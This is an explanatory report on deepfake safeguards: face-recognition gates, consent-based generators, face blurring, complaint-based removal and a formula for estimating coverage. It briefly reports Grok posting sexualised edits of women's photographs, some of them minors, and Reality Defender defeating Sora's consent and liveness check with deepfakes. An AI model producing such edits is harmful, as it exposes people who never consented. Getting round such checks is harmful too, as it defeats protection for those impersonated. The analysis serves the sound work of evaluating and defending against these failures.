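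They had four open models draw each name four times and used ArcFace to compare the faces. If a model has learned a face, its four pictures should resemble one another. If it is inventing, they should vary. The researchers measured this with the dispersion of the four templates:

δ = ¼ × (‖e₁ − ē‖² + ‖e₂ − ē‖² + ‖e₃ − ē‖² + ‖e₄ − ē‖²)

Each e is the template of one picture, scaled to length one, and ē is their average. Four identical templates give 0, and four that have nothing in common give 0.75. A second measure is whether the average face for one name closely resembles the average face for another, since a model that hasn't learned either name may draw much the same stock face for both.

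Neither measure needs a photograph of the person. Together, they explained 58% of the variation in how closely the pictures resembled the real person on Stable Diffusion XL, and 33% to 44% on the other three models. Among the better-known half of the names, they distinguished real names from invented ones about 90% of the time on Stable Diffusion XL. For the least-known tenth, they did no better than guessing on any model, as one would expect if the models had never learned those faces.

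People's fame correlated only moderately (0.36 to 0.53) with how closely the generated images resembled them. Likeness also depended on the model. The two Stable Diffusion XL models drew the American actress Casey Wilson recognisably, with similarity scores above 0.37, while the two Flux models drew somebody else and scored below 0.07. One generator may therefore be able to fake a person whom another has not learned to draw.

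The dataset is mostly White and male, and fame is measured by page views on English Wikipedia, which undercounts people famous elsewhere. Human raters' judgments of the likenesses agreed with ArcFace's scores better for White people (correlation 0.74) than for Asian people (0.36), and better for men than for women. An audit that relies on those scores could miss faces a model has learned if they belong to the groups ArcFace handles worst.

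### Famous enough to copy but not to protect

The cooking presenter is at risk if a generator has learned her face but its filters have not. The invented figures below compare her with a world-famous singer and with the pharmacist, whose picture appears only on her shop's website. They assume that an uploaded photograph always gives a good likeness and that the gate recognises each person equally often with or without an upload.

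| Person | Model can draw her from her name | Gate recognises her | Fakes from her name that get through | Fakes from a photograph that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | 90% | 95% | 4.5% | 5% |
| Presenter | 40% | 20% | 32% | 80% |
| Pharmacist | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

When users type only a name, the presenter is the easiest of the three to fake, because the gate protects the singer and the model can't draw the pharmacist. If users supply a photograph, the model can draw the pharmacist too, and she becomes the easiest to fake.

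Sony's results give only limited support to the middle row. Refusals rose less with popularity than reproductions did, which suggests that obscure subjects lose little protection. But a language model suggested the "less mainstream" subjects, so they were at least famous enough for that model to name, and probably much better known than local presenters.

NAMESAKES covers obscure people, but its four models ran without a commercial service's gates. Someone could send the same names to the commercial generators and record refusals as well as faces. The people to worry about are those whose four pictures resemble one another and whose names the service never refuses. A company could run this test on its own generator and add those names to its filters without waiting for complaints.

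### Photographs that users upload

When a user uploads a photograph, it supplies the likeness, so it doesn't matter whether the model has learned the person's face. A gate based on fame can still stop an edit of a famous singer if it examines the upload, but it has no reference for a pharmacist who isn't famous. An opt-out that worked only as a list of names would help neither of them, because the user doesn't need to type a name.

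For private people, the companies rely mostly on rules. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (July 2025) forbids editing pictures of any real person without their explicit consent. Its current *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using somebody's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". In March 2026, OpenAI said that Sora users could upload pictures of people after attesting that they had consent. Attestation may deter careless users and makes dishonest ones easier to punish, but a scammer will falsely claim to have consent.

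Some checks on uploads work without knowing who is in the picture. In 2025 OpenAI refused edits to photographs of children, using a classifier that sorts uploads into adult, child and no realistic person. On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, it correctly labelled 97% of the children but only 78% of the adults, partly because OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. That seems right, since mistaking a child for an adult could do much more harm than refusing to edit an adult's photograph.

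OpenAI has since added a check that considers an uploaded image and the requested edit together. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) warns that the model's greater realism could make deepfakes more convincing, and reports how often deliberately harmful prompts still produced a forbidden image. The rate was 1.1% for the main model and 1.6% for its predecessor, a difference that could be due to chance. The card groups compromising pictures of real people with religious satire and attempts to trick the safeguards, and the rate for that category was 1.6%. It gives no separate rate for real people and doesn't compare famous people with private ones. The Sony and NAMESAKES tests used only text prompts, so they can't supply these missing figures.

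Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had weak safeguards on editing strangers' photographs. In a scandal around New Year 2026, users of the social network X replied to pictures that women had posted and told Grok to show the women in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly, and some of them showed minors. Many of the targets were private people, whom a celebrity filter would not have recognised.

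X first limited image generation through Grok's public replies to paying subscribers, which made abusers easier to trace but still let subscribers make the edits. In mid-January it announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures to put real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. To enforce that rule, the software has to detect that a picture shows a real person and what kind of edit is requested, but it doesn't need to identify the person.

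## Calculating how many people are protected

Protection can fail because the person never enrolled, because the video never reached the matcher, because the matcher missed the face, or because nobody acted on the match. Coverage combines these failures in one figure, the share of harmful events against a group of people in which the protective action takes place:

coverage = E × R × (1 − M) × A

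- E is the share of the events that target somebody enrolled.
- R is the share of those events that reach the matcher.
- M is the miss rate among the events that reach it.
- A is the share of correct matches that lead to the protective action.

Each factor is conditional on the one before it. For YouTube, R is the share of fakes of enrolled people that the software searches, not the share of all uploads it searches. For an image generator, E is the share of requests that depict somebody the filters are set up to recognize.

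E is a share of events, not of people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 presenters have enrolled, and scammers make five fakes of each enrolled presenter and one of each other presenter. Then 10% of presenters are enrolled, but 500 of the 1,400 fakes, or 36%, show an enrolled presenter. The share of people enrolled can be used in place of E only if scammers target enrolled and unenrolled people at the same rate per person.

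The result also depends on which events are counted. If half of the fakes of a presenter are on other sites, her coverage across the whole internet is half of her coverage on YouTube. Timing also matters, because a video that YouTube removes after a week may already have led to most of its pill sales. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, an essay on protecting people and equipment at the LHC particle accelerator, counts a safeguard as useful only if it acts before the harm becomes irreversible. By that standard, A should leave out matches that somebody acted on too late.

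### A worked example

The example below uses invented figures for 1,000 fakes of people in group A, where E is 0.8, and 1,000 fakes of people in group B, where E is 0.1. In both groups, R is 0.9, the miss rate is 20%, and A is 0.9.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Show somebody enrolled | 800 | 100 |
| Reach the matcher | 720 | 90 |
| Matched | 576 | 72 |
| Followed by the protective action | 518 | 65 |

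Coverage is 52% for group A and 6.5% for group B. A perfect matcher would raise these figures to 65% and 8%, so group A would still have about eight times the coverage of group B. The gap would grow from 45.5 to 57 percentage points, because better matching helps only people who have enrolled.

Without the perfect matcher, group A gets eight times as much protection as group B, but group B has only about twice as many unstopped fakes (935 versus 482). NIST reports miss rates instead of hit rates partly because readers hardly notice the difference between two figures near 100%. For coverage, it helps to report both protection and failures, since a company that reports only a ratio can make the gap look larger or smaller than it is.

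### Mistakes in multiplying the factors

Detection failures are easy to count twice. NIST's miss rate already includes searches in which the software found no face, could not process a poor image or crashed. If the software finds the face in 95% of clips and has a miss rate of 20% by NIST's definition, the share of searches that succeed is 80%, not 76% (0.95 × 0.8). Grother and colleagues did not report missed detections separately in NIST's 2024 video test, so nobody can remove them from the published rates. If a test starts with cropped faces, its miss rate leaves out detection failures, and the success rate does need to be multiplied by the detection rate.

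NIST's figures leave out other failures. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, advise raising the miss rate to account for pictures in a real database that no software can match, such as those that show no face, several people or a face printed on clothing. NIST built its mugshot trials to keep such pictures to a minimum. If 1% of an operator's reference pictures were like this, a miss rate of 0.1% would rise to about 1.1%.

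Multiplying averages can also give the wrong result when the factors are related. Suppose half of the scam ads are crude and half are polished, and that a filter passes 90% of the crude ads and 30% of the polished ones to the matcher, or 60% on average. The matcher misses 5% of the faces in one half and 35% in the other, an average of 20%. Multiplying the averages gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of scam ads matched. The true share is 52.5% if the crude ads have the clearer faces, and 43.5% if the polished ads do. Sakharov writes the probability of an accident as a similar chain of conditional probabilities, and warns that a simple product can be inadequate when the steps depend on each other or share a cause.

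The last two factors are probably related in this way at a pub door. According to Grother and colleagues, image quality affects the accuracy of human reviewers as well as software. A blurred picture of a barred gambler therefore makes the software less likely to find a match and staff more likely to reject any match it does find.

Two causes of misses can produce more misses together than their separate miss rates suggest. Suppose a gate misses 2% of people and, as in the ageing table, scores form a bell curve. Seven years of ageing lower everyone's score by one standard deviation, which raises the miss rate to 15%. Suppose blur alone has the same effect. If the two were independent chances of failure, the combined miss rate would be 27%. But together they lower scores by two standard deviations, so the miss rate is 48%. An operator with poor cameras and old photographs needs a test with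 both conditions present.

The factors should also describe the same people. The product of Meta's enrolment share, a miss rate that NIST measured on actors, and a removal rate from YouTube would not describe any real group. If no better evidence is available, the calculation should cite the source of each factor and give a range.

### Which factor matters most

Coverage cannot be higher than the smallest factor, so Group B's coverage cannot exceed 10%, however good the matcher is. The table below varies only the miss rate and keeps the other invented factors. The miss-rate ranges come from measurements that used different software, people and thresholds.

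| What varies | Miss rate | Coverage of group A | Coverage of group B | Section with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, with leading algorithms and good photographs | 0.1% to 5% | 65% to 62% | 8.1% to 7.7% | Match thresholds, gallery size and false alarms |
| Footage, from a boarding gate to celebrity news clips | 0% to 20% | 65% to 52% | 8.1% to 6.5% | Poor images, covered faces and generated faces |
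| Makeup filter, two tools | 43% to 59% | 37% to 27% | 4.6% to 3.3% | Poor images, covered faces and generated faces |
| Age of a child's photograph, from under 2 to nearly 8 years | 1.5% to 28.7% | 64% to 46% | 8.0% to 5.8% | Ageing adults and growing children |
| Demographic group, one algorithm at a strict threshold | 1% to 17% | 64% to 54% | 8.0% to 6.7% | Unequal error rates between demographic groups |

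Even in its worst row, group A has more than three times group B's best coverage. The matcher would have to miss 87.5% of group A's fakes before group A's coverage fell to what group B would have with a perfect matcher. Raising enrolment would therefore help group B far more than improving the matcher. In group A, perfect matching and full enrolment would each raise coverage to 65%.

The table also shows that the size of a gap between groups can vary by stage. In the last row, miss rates differ by a factor of 17, but coverage differs by a factor of only 1.2. The miss rate still matters most to enrolled people in the group that is missed more often, because their own E is 1 and they have already done everything asked of them.

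Enrolling more people can reduce protection for those already enrolled, since a larger gallery may force the operator to raise the threshold. In the earlier invented example, growing the gallery from 10,000 to 100,000 people raised the miss rate from 2% to 5%. If the original 10,000 people were a tenth of the group, enrolling everybody would raise the group's coverage from about 8% to 77%. Coverage among the people enrolled from the start would fall from 79% to 77%, a small loss compared with the gain for the other 90,000.

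R, the share of cases that reach the matcher, may be the weakest factor in some systems, and operators have published little about it. Meta reports that wider face matching more than doubled the number of celeb-bait ads it could detect. It does not report what share of all celeb-bait ads reaches the matcher. R is zero for a self-excluded gambler who has moved to a pub without cameras.

### One target, many attempts

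Coverage describes a single event, but a well-known presenter may face dozens. As with a scammer's repeated uploads, if the gate misses each fake independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n fakes gets past it is:

1 − (1 − M)ⁿ

With a miss rate of 20%, the chance that at least one of ten fakes succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. With a miss rate of 5%, it is 40%. The chance is higher when the other ways to fail are included. An enrolled member of group A has a 65% chance of being protected against each fake, so the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 99%.

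Independence is a strong assumption, because misses probably cluster on certain people. If the gate misses every fake of 20% of people and none of the rest, the chance that a given person has at least one fake get through is only 20%, but all ten get through for each person affected. If half the people have a miss rate of 5% and half have one of 35%, the chance is 69%. In both cases, as under independence, the average is two missed fakes per person, so users who are given only the average can't tell whether the misses are spread across many people or concentrated on a few.

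Which of these figures to use depends on the harm. A gambler can lose a month's wages in one undetected night, so the chance of any failure matters most. For the presenter, the number of fakes that get through matters more, and so does the size of their audience. The formula gives a fake with a million views the same weight as one with ten, but a platform that knows the view counts could weight each fake by its views.

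### Failures that stay hidden until protection is needed

Safety engineers have long dealt with equipment that breaks without anybody noticing. A fire pump can seize in March, and nobody finds out until a fire in October. US aviation rules, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 25.4*, call a hidden fault a significant latent failure if, combined with another specific failure or event, it would lead to a hazardous or catastrophic condition.

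*Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) sorts dangerous failures into those that automatic diagnostics detect while the system runs, those that only a proof test reveals, and those that only a real emergency reveals. A proof test is a deliberate trial of the equipment at set intervals. For a gate at a pub door, diagnostics would report a camera that has lost power, and a proof test would reveal a camera that somebody has knocked out of position. A disguise that no tester has thought of would be discovered only when a barred gambler used it, and might go unnoticed even then.

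The time between proof tests determines how long a hidden fault lasts. Suppose a camera gets knocked out of position about once a year, at random, and only a test reveals it. With a test every year, the camera is out of position about 37% of the time, and with a monthly test, about 4%. (The formula is 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ λT, where λ is the number of faults per year and T is the time between tests in years.)

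Unlike a fire pump, an identity-recognition gate misses some people even when it works exactly as designed. One successful recognition is therefore not enough to test it, and the tester needs many cases to measure how often it fails.

### Planted test cases

The direct way to measure misses is to run test cases where the tester already knows the right answer. For example, a tester could upload fakes of enrolled volunteers to a video platform, or a gambling regulator could send volunteers to a pub.

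The number of cases limits how precisely a test can measure a gate's miss rate. If a gate misses 20 of 100 planted fakes, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 29%. If it misses none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. These ranges apply to each group separately, so comparing six demographic groups takes about a hundred cases in each, and more if the differences are small.

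Sakharov distinguishes tests of a single part from end-to-end tests, and notes that passing a single-part test doesn't show that the whole protection will work. Running fakes through YouTube's matching software would measure M but neither R nor A. Sending a volunteer into a pub measures all three, if the staff don't know about the test and the tester records whether anyone asked the volunteer to leave. On a video platform, an end-to-end test would mean publishing a fake, at least briefly. Using a harmless video that sells nothing, on an account with few followers, would limit the risk, but a filter that looks for scams might miss it.

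Planted cases include only the conditions that testers think of. Volunteers walk in normally unless somebody tells them to wear a cap, and testers use generators they already know about. Planted tests also cannot measure the enrolment rate, because the tester has enrolled everybody in them.

### Audits of what the gate let through

An operator can instead take a random sample of the items the gate passed and have people check it for misses. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, studied this method for harmful posts. They built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of which were toxic. The filter was right about nearly 95% of the comments, but it found only 33% of the toxic ones. Its high accuracy came almost entirely from correctly ignoring harmless comments, so reporting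 accuracy alone can hide a high miss rate.

Audits need large samples because misses are rare. If one passed item in 1,000 is a miss, estimating that rate to within a fifth of its value takes a random sample of about 96,000 items. In the earlier example, the face search missed 20 of the 100 scams among a million ads. Estimating that number as precisely would require sampling more than four fifths of the ads.

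Wei and colleagues reduce the labelling work with stratified sampling. A second classifier sorts the passed items into bins by how suspicious they look, and auditors label more items from the bins where the answer is least certain. In their simulation, the best version cut labelling by up to half. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but does not bias the result, because people label the sample and every bin contributes to the estimate. In a face search, the similarity score could be used to form the bins. Auditors could concentrate on faces that scored just below the threshold, as long as they also sampled the far larger number with low scores.

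Auditing faces is harder than auditing comments, however, because nobody can remember a gallery of 500,000 people. The auditor would have to see each sampled face next to its closest matches from the gallery, and would miss anyone whose gallery picture was not among those matches. Audits are also impossible where the operator has discarded the images, as gambling venues do under the New South Wales code.

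According to Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, EU reporting templates now require platforms to describe the accuracy, precision and recall of their automatic removals, and the method behind each figure. (Precision is the share of removals that were right, and recall is the share of violations that the system found.) But the rules do not define what data platforms must use to compute accuracy, so a platform may use complaints instead of a sample, and its accuracy figure would improve if it upheld fewer complaints.

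### Comparing two independent sources

An operator can also estimate the number of misses by comparing the gate's flags with another source of detections, such as user reports. Suppose that in one month the gate flags 60 fakes of enrolled people, users report 40, and 24 appear on both lists. The gate found 24 of the 40 fakes that users reported, or 60%. If those 40 are typical, the gate found 60% of all the fakes, so the total is 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100 and the gate missed 40.

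| | Users reported it | Users did not report it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate flagged it | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Gate missed it | 16 | 24 (estimated) | 40 (estimated) |
| Total | 40 | 60 (estimated) | 100 (estimated) |

Biologists can estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking one catch and checking what share of a second catch has marks. In an example from *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023), a biologist marks seven fish and then finds marks on 40% of the second catch. This gives an estimate of about 17 fish, when the true number is 18. Factories can estimate the total number of defects in the same way by having two inspectors check the same goods. They need only the number of defects that each inspector found alone and the number that both found, according to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017).

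The method assumes that users are equally likely to report a fake whether or not the gate finds it. In practice, a sharp, popular video is easier for the software to match and more likely to attract reports. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. If another 100 fakes were so obscure or distorted that neither the gate nor any user found them, the three counts would be the same, but the gate would have found 30% of 200 fakes, not 60% of 100.

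Dependence can also bias the estimate in the other direction. Suppose the platform removes half of the 60 flagged fakes before users can see them. User reports then fall from 40 to 28 and the overlap falls from 24 to 12, which gives an estimate of 140 fakes. The gate would appear to have found 43% of them. The operator can avoid this by running the gate silently on a random selection of uploads for a few days, though some fakes would stay online longer.

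The lists also have to cover the same period and the same group of people, contain only fakes, and have enough detail to tell when two entries refer to the same video. If reviewers miss that a user reported a copy of a video the gate had flagged, they will undercount the overlap and overestimate the total.

Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, reject this kind of estimate. For wrongful removals, where the two sources are audits and users' appeals, they call the result "unstable to the point of uselessness" because an obvious mistake is likely to turn up in both. They propose an upper limit instead. A fake is a known miss if the gate passed it, a user reported it and the platform confirmed it. With 60 correct matches and 16 confirmed misses, the gate cannot have found more than 60 ÷ 76, or 79%, of the fakes. If up to a quarter of the 16 were not real misses, the limit rises to 60 ÷ 72,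 or 83%. The limit holds no matter how few people report fakes or which fakes they report. The paper is purely theoretical, and nobody has yet shown how informative such limits are on a platform's real records.

The two methods can be used together. If the sources tend to find the same fakes and no other bias offsets this, the two-source method overestimates the share the gate found, so the true share is at most about 60%. This ceiling is more useful than 79%, but unlike the 79%, it depends on a judgement about how users behave.

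Neither method can show that a gate is working well. Agarwal and colleagues want operators to describe a month without confirmed reports as unexamined rather than clean, and say that a fall in such reports is never an improvement by itself. Groups that report less will also appear better protected than they are.

Barred gamblers are an extreme case, because a gambler who gets past the camera is unlikely to report it. The second source would have to be staff or inspectors, and a hat pulled low can hide a face from both them and the camera. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. If the camera and the staff each miss 20% of barred gamblers independently, 4% get past both. If a shared cause, such as a disguise, defeats both on 10% of visits, Sakharov's formula gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 13.6%. Comparing the two lists cannot reveal the misses due to the shared cause.

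## Protection that does not need to recognise the person

Every protective gate described so far lets the service go ahead unless the software recognises somebody. An operator can reverse this default and refuse the service unless the software recognises a person who has agreed to it. Both designs can run on the same face-recognition model, but their errors affect different people.

### Reversing the default

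Suppose the cooking presenter enrols with a video generator that will depict her only at her own request. The table compares the generator's errors with those of a gate like YouTube's, which looks for fakes of her.

| Error | Protect if recognised | Allow only if recognised as consenting |
|---|---|---|
| Miss: the software fails to recognise the presenter | A fake of her stays online, and she hears nothing | The generator refuses her own request, and she tries again |
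| False match: the software takes somebody else for her | A stranger's video appears in her list | The other person can make videos of her |

A missed match now delays the presenter by a minute, and she knows it happened, so the operator can set a strict threshold. In the invented figures used earlier, a threshold of 0.45 allowed one false match in 100 million comparisons but missed 15% of genuine images. If an honest presenter tries three times and the attempts are independent, all three fail only 0.3% of the time. At a protective gate, retrying helps the scammer instead.

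The consent check also compares her with a single stored template, so the risk of a false match does not grow as more people enrol. The operator can require a good picture, which YouTube cannot do for a scammer's video. For its own version of such a check, Google's *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps* tells people to hold the phone at eye level in moderate light and to take off hats, masks and sunglasses.

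The dangerous error is now the false match. Impersonation, a minor worry at a protective gate, becomes the main attack.

The idea behind the second design comes from computer security. In a 1975 article in the Proceedings of the IEEE, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for protecting stored information. One, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse somebody who should have access, which people soon notice, whereas a mistake in one that picks out whom to exclude tends to let somebody in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. A protect-if-recognised gate works by exclusion, since it lets through everything it doesn't recognise.

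Another of their principles, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. Generators that ask for consent have had more trouble with this principle than with the others.

### Generators that ask for consent

OpenAI's Sora app was the best-known attempt. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), it launched with a rule against videos of real people, except users who had agreed through a feature called cameo. Ostrovsky's *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* (2025) explains that the app scanned the user's face and ran a liveness check to confirm that a live person was in front of the camera. The scan served as both proof of consent and the data for generating the person. Users could then let friends put them in videos.

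Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, got past the check within 24 hours. Its researchers built fakes of chief executives and entertainers from public footage, such as interviews and earnings calls, and succeeded with every likeness they tried. OpenAI replied that the researchers had used a sophisticated deepfake system and that it was continually strengthening Sora. Reality Defender profits from alarm about deepfakes, and Ostrovsky does not give the number of likenesses. Even so, a check that fails against fakes made from public footage gives the least protection to people who appear on television, such as the presenter.

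OpenAI let the owner of a cameo, later renamed a character, see and delete every video that included it, even other users' drafts. This is a good safeguard if the right person enrolled. If an impostor enrolled the presenter's face under his own account, the notifications and drafts would go to him instead of her.

Other users made videos of people who had never enrolled. Bryan Cranston told the actors' union SAG-AFTRA that users had generated footage of him during the invitation-only launch, despite the opt-in policy, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*. The union says OpenAI apologised and agreed to work with it and the talent agencies on stronger safeguards.

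The Cranston videos point to a weakness in the rule that only consenting people may appear. When a user types a prompt, the generator produces a face, and the operator can apply the rule only if it realises that the face belongs to a real person. That requires a filter that recognises Cranston, so the system still protected only the people it recognised. A generator could avoid this by refusing to draw any realistic person who has not enrolled, but then users could not make scenes with invented people, such as a waiter.

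Photographs are easier to control, since software can refuse every upload that shows a realistic person without knowing who it is, as Sora originally did. When OpenAI replaced this ban with attestation, it set stricter content limits for videos made from these uploads than for those made with characters, but users could skip the face scan by attesting falsely.

Sora's closure seems unrelated to these problems. OpenAI ended the app on 26 April 2026 and scheduled developers' access to end on 24 September, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The company cited a need to focus and growing demand for computing power, and CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* notes that the app had been losing popularity. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the app might return.

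Google now offers something similar to adults with a paid plan, who can record their face and voice to create an avatar that only they can use. The feature is not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. In May 2026, YouTube added avatars made from a live selfie recording. But Google also tells Gemini users that they can still upload photos instead, and PPC Land's *YouTube brings Gemini Omni and personal avatars to Shorts at Google I/O* (2026) reports that people who remix somebody else's short video can supply up to three reference photos. The avatar check stops a stranger from using the presenter's avatar but not from uploading her photograph, so any protection against that has to come from other filters.

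### Blurring every face

Google Street View protects passers-by without identifying them. Its software looks for faces and number plates and blurs any it finds before publication. This requires no enrolment, gallery or similarity threshold, but the software still has to detect the face.

In *Large-Scale Privacy Protection in Google Street View* (2009), Frome et al. reported that the system sufficiently blurred more than 89% of faces and 94% to 96% of licence plates in its test images. They tuned the detector to catch as many faces as possible, accepted many false alarms, and removed some of these in a second step. Google's help page says that blurring works in "99% of cases", but doesn't define a case. People the software misses can ask Google to blur more, including their whole body, car or house.

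Current anonymization tools vary widely. In *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation*, Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026) compared their own tool, FM-Anonymize, with four others on images from vehicle cameras. They counted a face as protected if the blur covered at least 80% of the labelled area.

| Tool | Protected, own recordings | Protected, public test set | Located, public test set | False blurs, public test set |
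|---|---|---|---|---|
| FM-Anonymize | 97.1% | 97.8% | 98.0% | 6,439 |
| UrbanAnonymizer | 93.7% | 82.1% | 99.1% | 46,097 |
| deface | 96.6% | 15.9% | 84.8% | 5,040 |
| EgoBlur, looser threshold | 59.9% | 3.8% | 54.2% | 1,554 |
| EgoBlur, default threshold | 42.7% | 1.7% | 20.8% | 110 |
| Autoware anonymizer | 10.6% | 2.7% | 38.9% | 501 |

The figures for the public set are low partly because of how they were measured. Its labels enclose the whole head, so a tool that blurs only the face can find someone and still fail the 80% test, even though Buettner and colleagues enlarged every tool's blurs to compensate. The column for faces located is the better guide to detection, but EgoBlur at its default setting still located only about a fifth of the faces. The public set is the fairer test of Buettner and colleagues' own tool, because they set its thresholds on their own recordings.

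A false blur spoils only a few pixels, so an operator can tolerate far more false alarms when blurring images than at a gate that removes videos. UrbanAnonymizer made about 14 false blurs per image. FM-Anonymize normally skips faces smaller than eight pixels across. Without that limit, it protected 37 more of the 3,597 faces but made about 28,000 more false blurs, or roughly 760 for each extra face. That may be acceptable in street pictures, but no platform could remove 760 innocent videos to catch one more fake.

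Face blurring that misses only a small share of faces can still leave many people exposed in a large dataset. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion images and captions from the web for training AI models. Its download script blurs detected faces by default, but they estimate that it misses real faces in at least 100 million images, less than 1% of the collection. Anyone who downloads the images can also turn the blurring off, and the face positions published for the script to use make it easy to extract the faces.

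Blurring a face does not always hide the person's identity either. *Privacy Blur* (2025) describes an attack that approximately reverses the blurring in standard image libraries. When Buettner and colleagues used ArcFace to match lightly blurred faces with the original pictures, it ranked the right original first about half the time. An operator can blur more heavily or paint over the face, as Buettner and colleagues did with number plates.

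Blurring faces works for street pictures because people don't look at them for the faces. Viewers of a cooking programme need to see the presenter, so YouTube could not solve its deepfake problem by blurring every face.

### Banning sexualised edits of any real person

X's rule against Grok edits that put real people in revealing clothing doesn't depend on who is in the picture, but the software can still be wrong about whether the picture shows a real person or whether the edit is sexual.

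If a classifier that checks for realistic people takes an AI-made portrait for a photograph, it refuses a request that harms nobody. If it takes a filtered photograph of a woman for a drawing, it allows the edit, and she is as exposed as if a face matcher had missed her. OpenAI's 2025 classifier labelled only 78% of adults correctly, so the task is harder than it sounds. The harm depends on which wrong label the classifier gives. An adult mistaken for a child gets stricter protection, and only the label "no realistic person" removes the protection.

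An operator can avoid judging whether a person is real by refusing sexual images of everybody, though this also blocks some legitimate fiction and art. In OpenAI's tests of Sora 2 on deliberately difficult prompts, the filters let through 1.6% of forbidden sexual videos that used a real person's likeness and wrongly blocked 2.4% of acceptable ones. For videos without a likeness, the figures were 4.0% and 3.8%. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI reports that 0.5% of prompts designed to produce sexual images did so, compared with 2.1% for the previous version, but the difference could be due to chance.

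Those rates are far below the miss rates of face matchers on difficult footage, and the filters work without identifying the person in the picture. But the filters apply only to OpenAI's own services.

### Removal on complaint, and the law

Anyone can ask YouTube to remove an AI-made imitation of their face or voice, whether or not they have enrolled. YouTube argues that these requests are essential because a platform cannot otherwise tell authorised content from harmful fakes. This is a fair point, since only the presenter or her agent knows whether she agreed to a video.

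But *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a Miami law review post on Sora, objects that relying on complaints makes individuals and estates search the internet for misuse. Hong and colleagues make the same objection to opt-out tools for training data. Responses to complaints also come late. If a scam video gets half its views in the first two days, a platform that takes 48 hours to act prevents at most half the harm, even if the victim complains as soon as the video appears.

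US law already sets that 48-hour limit for some intimate images. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, prohibits publishing intimate images, including AI-made ones, of minors or of adults who have not consented, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. The Federal Trade Commission has enforced the removal rule since May 2026. The presenter could not use the law against the diet-pill video, which is not intimate.

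The NO FAKES bill would cover that video. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reports that senators reintroduced it in May 2026, the fourth version since 2023. It would give every person, famous or not, a federal right over highly realistic computer-generated copies of their voice or face, lasting up to 70 years after death. Online services that knowingly host unauthorised copies and fail to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work. The Senate Judiciary Committee scheduled a vote for June. In September, *Is This Real?*, an overview by the law firm Wiley, still described protection as a mix of new state laws and older intellectual-property rules, which suggests the bill had not become law by then.

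According to Tech Times, the bill would make platforms monitor for such copies as well as remove them on request. This duty could bring the recognition gate back, because a platform can't look for fakes of the pharmacist without a template of her face. Platforms could then monitor only for people who had enrolled, even though everybody would have the right.

Denmark is moving in the same direction with a plan to restrict deepfakes made without consent, which McConvey (2026) reported in October in *Denmark moves to give people legal control over deepfake likenesses*.

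Broader bans face obstacles under free-speech law. In August 2025 a US federal judge struck down a California law against election deepfakes after X sued the state. Ostrovsky cites a policy expert who says rules requiring labels on AI content are therefore more common than outright bans.

### Why recognition gates are still useful

Refusing by default works badly where most uses are lawful. If YouTube published only videos in which everybody had consented, a reporter who filmed a crowded street would need permission from each passer-by, and a politician could block a clip of her own speech by refusing consent. Satire would be affected most, because few people would consent to being mocked.

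Saltzer and Schroeder treated their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A violation was a reason to review the design and check that somebody had dealt with the problem or found it unimportant. When an image generator refuses a request, the user usually loses one picture, so it is reasonable to require consent for realistic images made from a photograph of somebody. When a site that hosts other people's videos refuses one, it suppresses speech. Sexual images made without consent are an exception on both, because refusing them blocks hardly any lawful use.

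Recognition gates also find fakes that no victim or viewer would report. A convincing scam may attract few complaints because its viewers believe it, and it may reach only people who have never met the presenter it impersonates. A gate that misses 20% of such videos is still much better for her than waiting for a viewer to alert her.

### Combining the layers

An operator can use more than one design. As an invented example, suppose that the layers fail independently and that scammers upload 1,000 fakes of the presenter, who is enrolled, and 1,000 of the pharmacist, who is not.

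| After each layer | Fakes of the presenter left | Fakes of the pharmacist left |
|---|---|---|
| Scam classifier removes half | 500 | 500 |
| Face matching removes 80% of fakes of enrolled people | 100 | 500 |
| Complaints remove 30% of the rest | 70 | 350 |

The scam classifier and the complaints cut the pharmacist's fakes from 1,000 to 350. The presenter would also have 350 left without face matching. The classifier and the complaints therefore help people outside the face-matching gallery most.

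The number of fakes removed depends on whether either layer can remove a video alone. If the platform removed a video only when the scam classifier flagged it and the face also matched, it would remove 400 fakes of the presenter before any complaints, instead of 900. Requiring both keeps false alarms down, as in Meta's scam-ad matching. As a compromise, the platform could remove videos that both layers flag and, as YouTube does, send the presenter any other face match to review.

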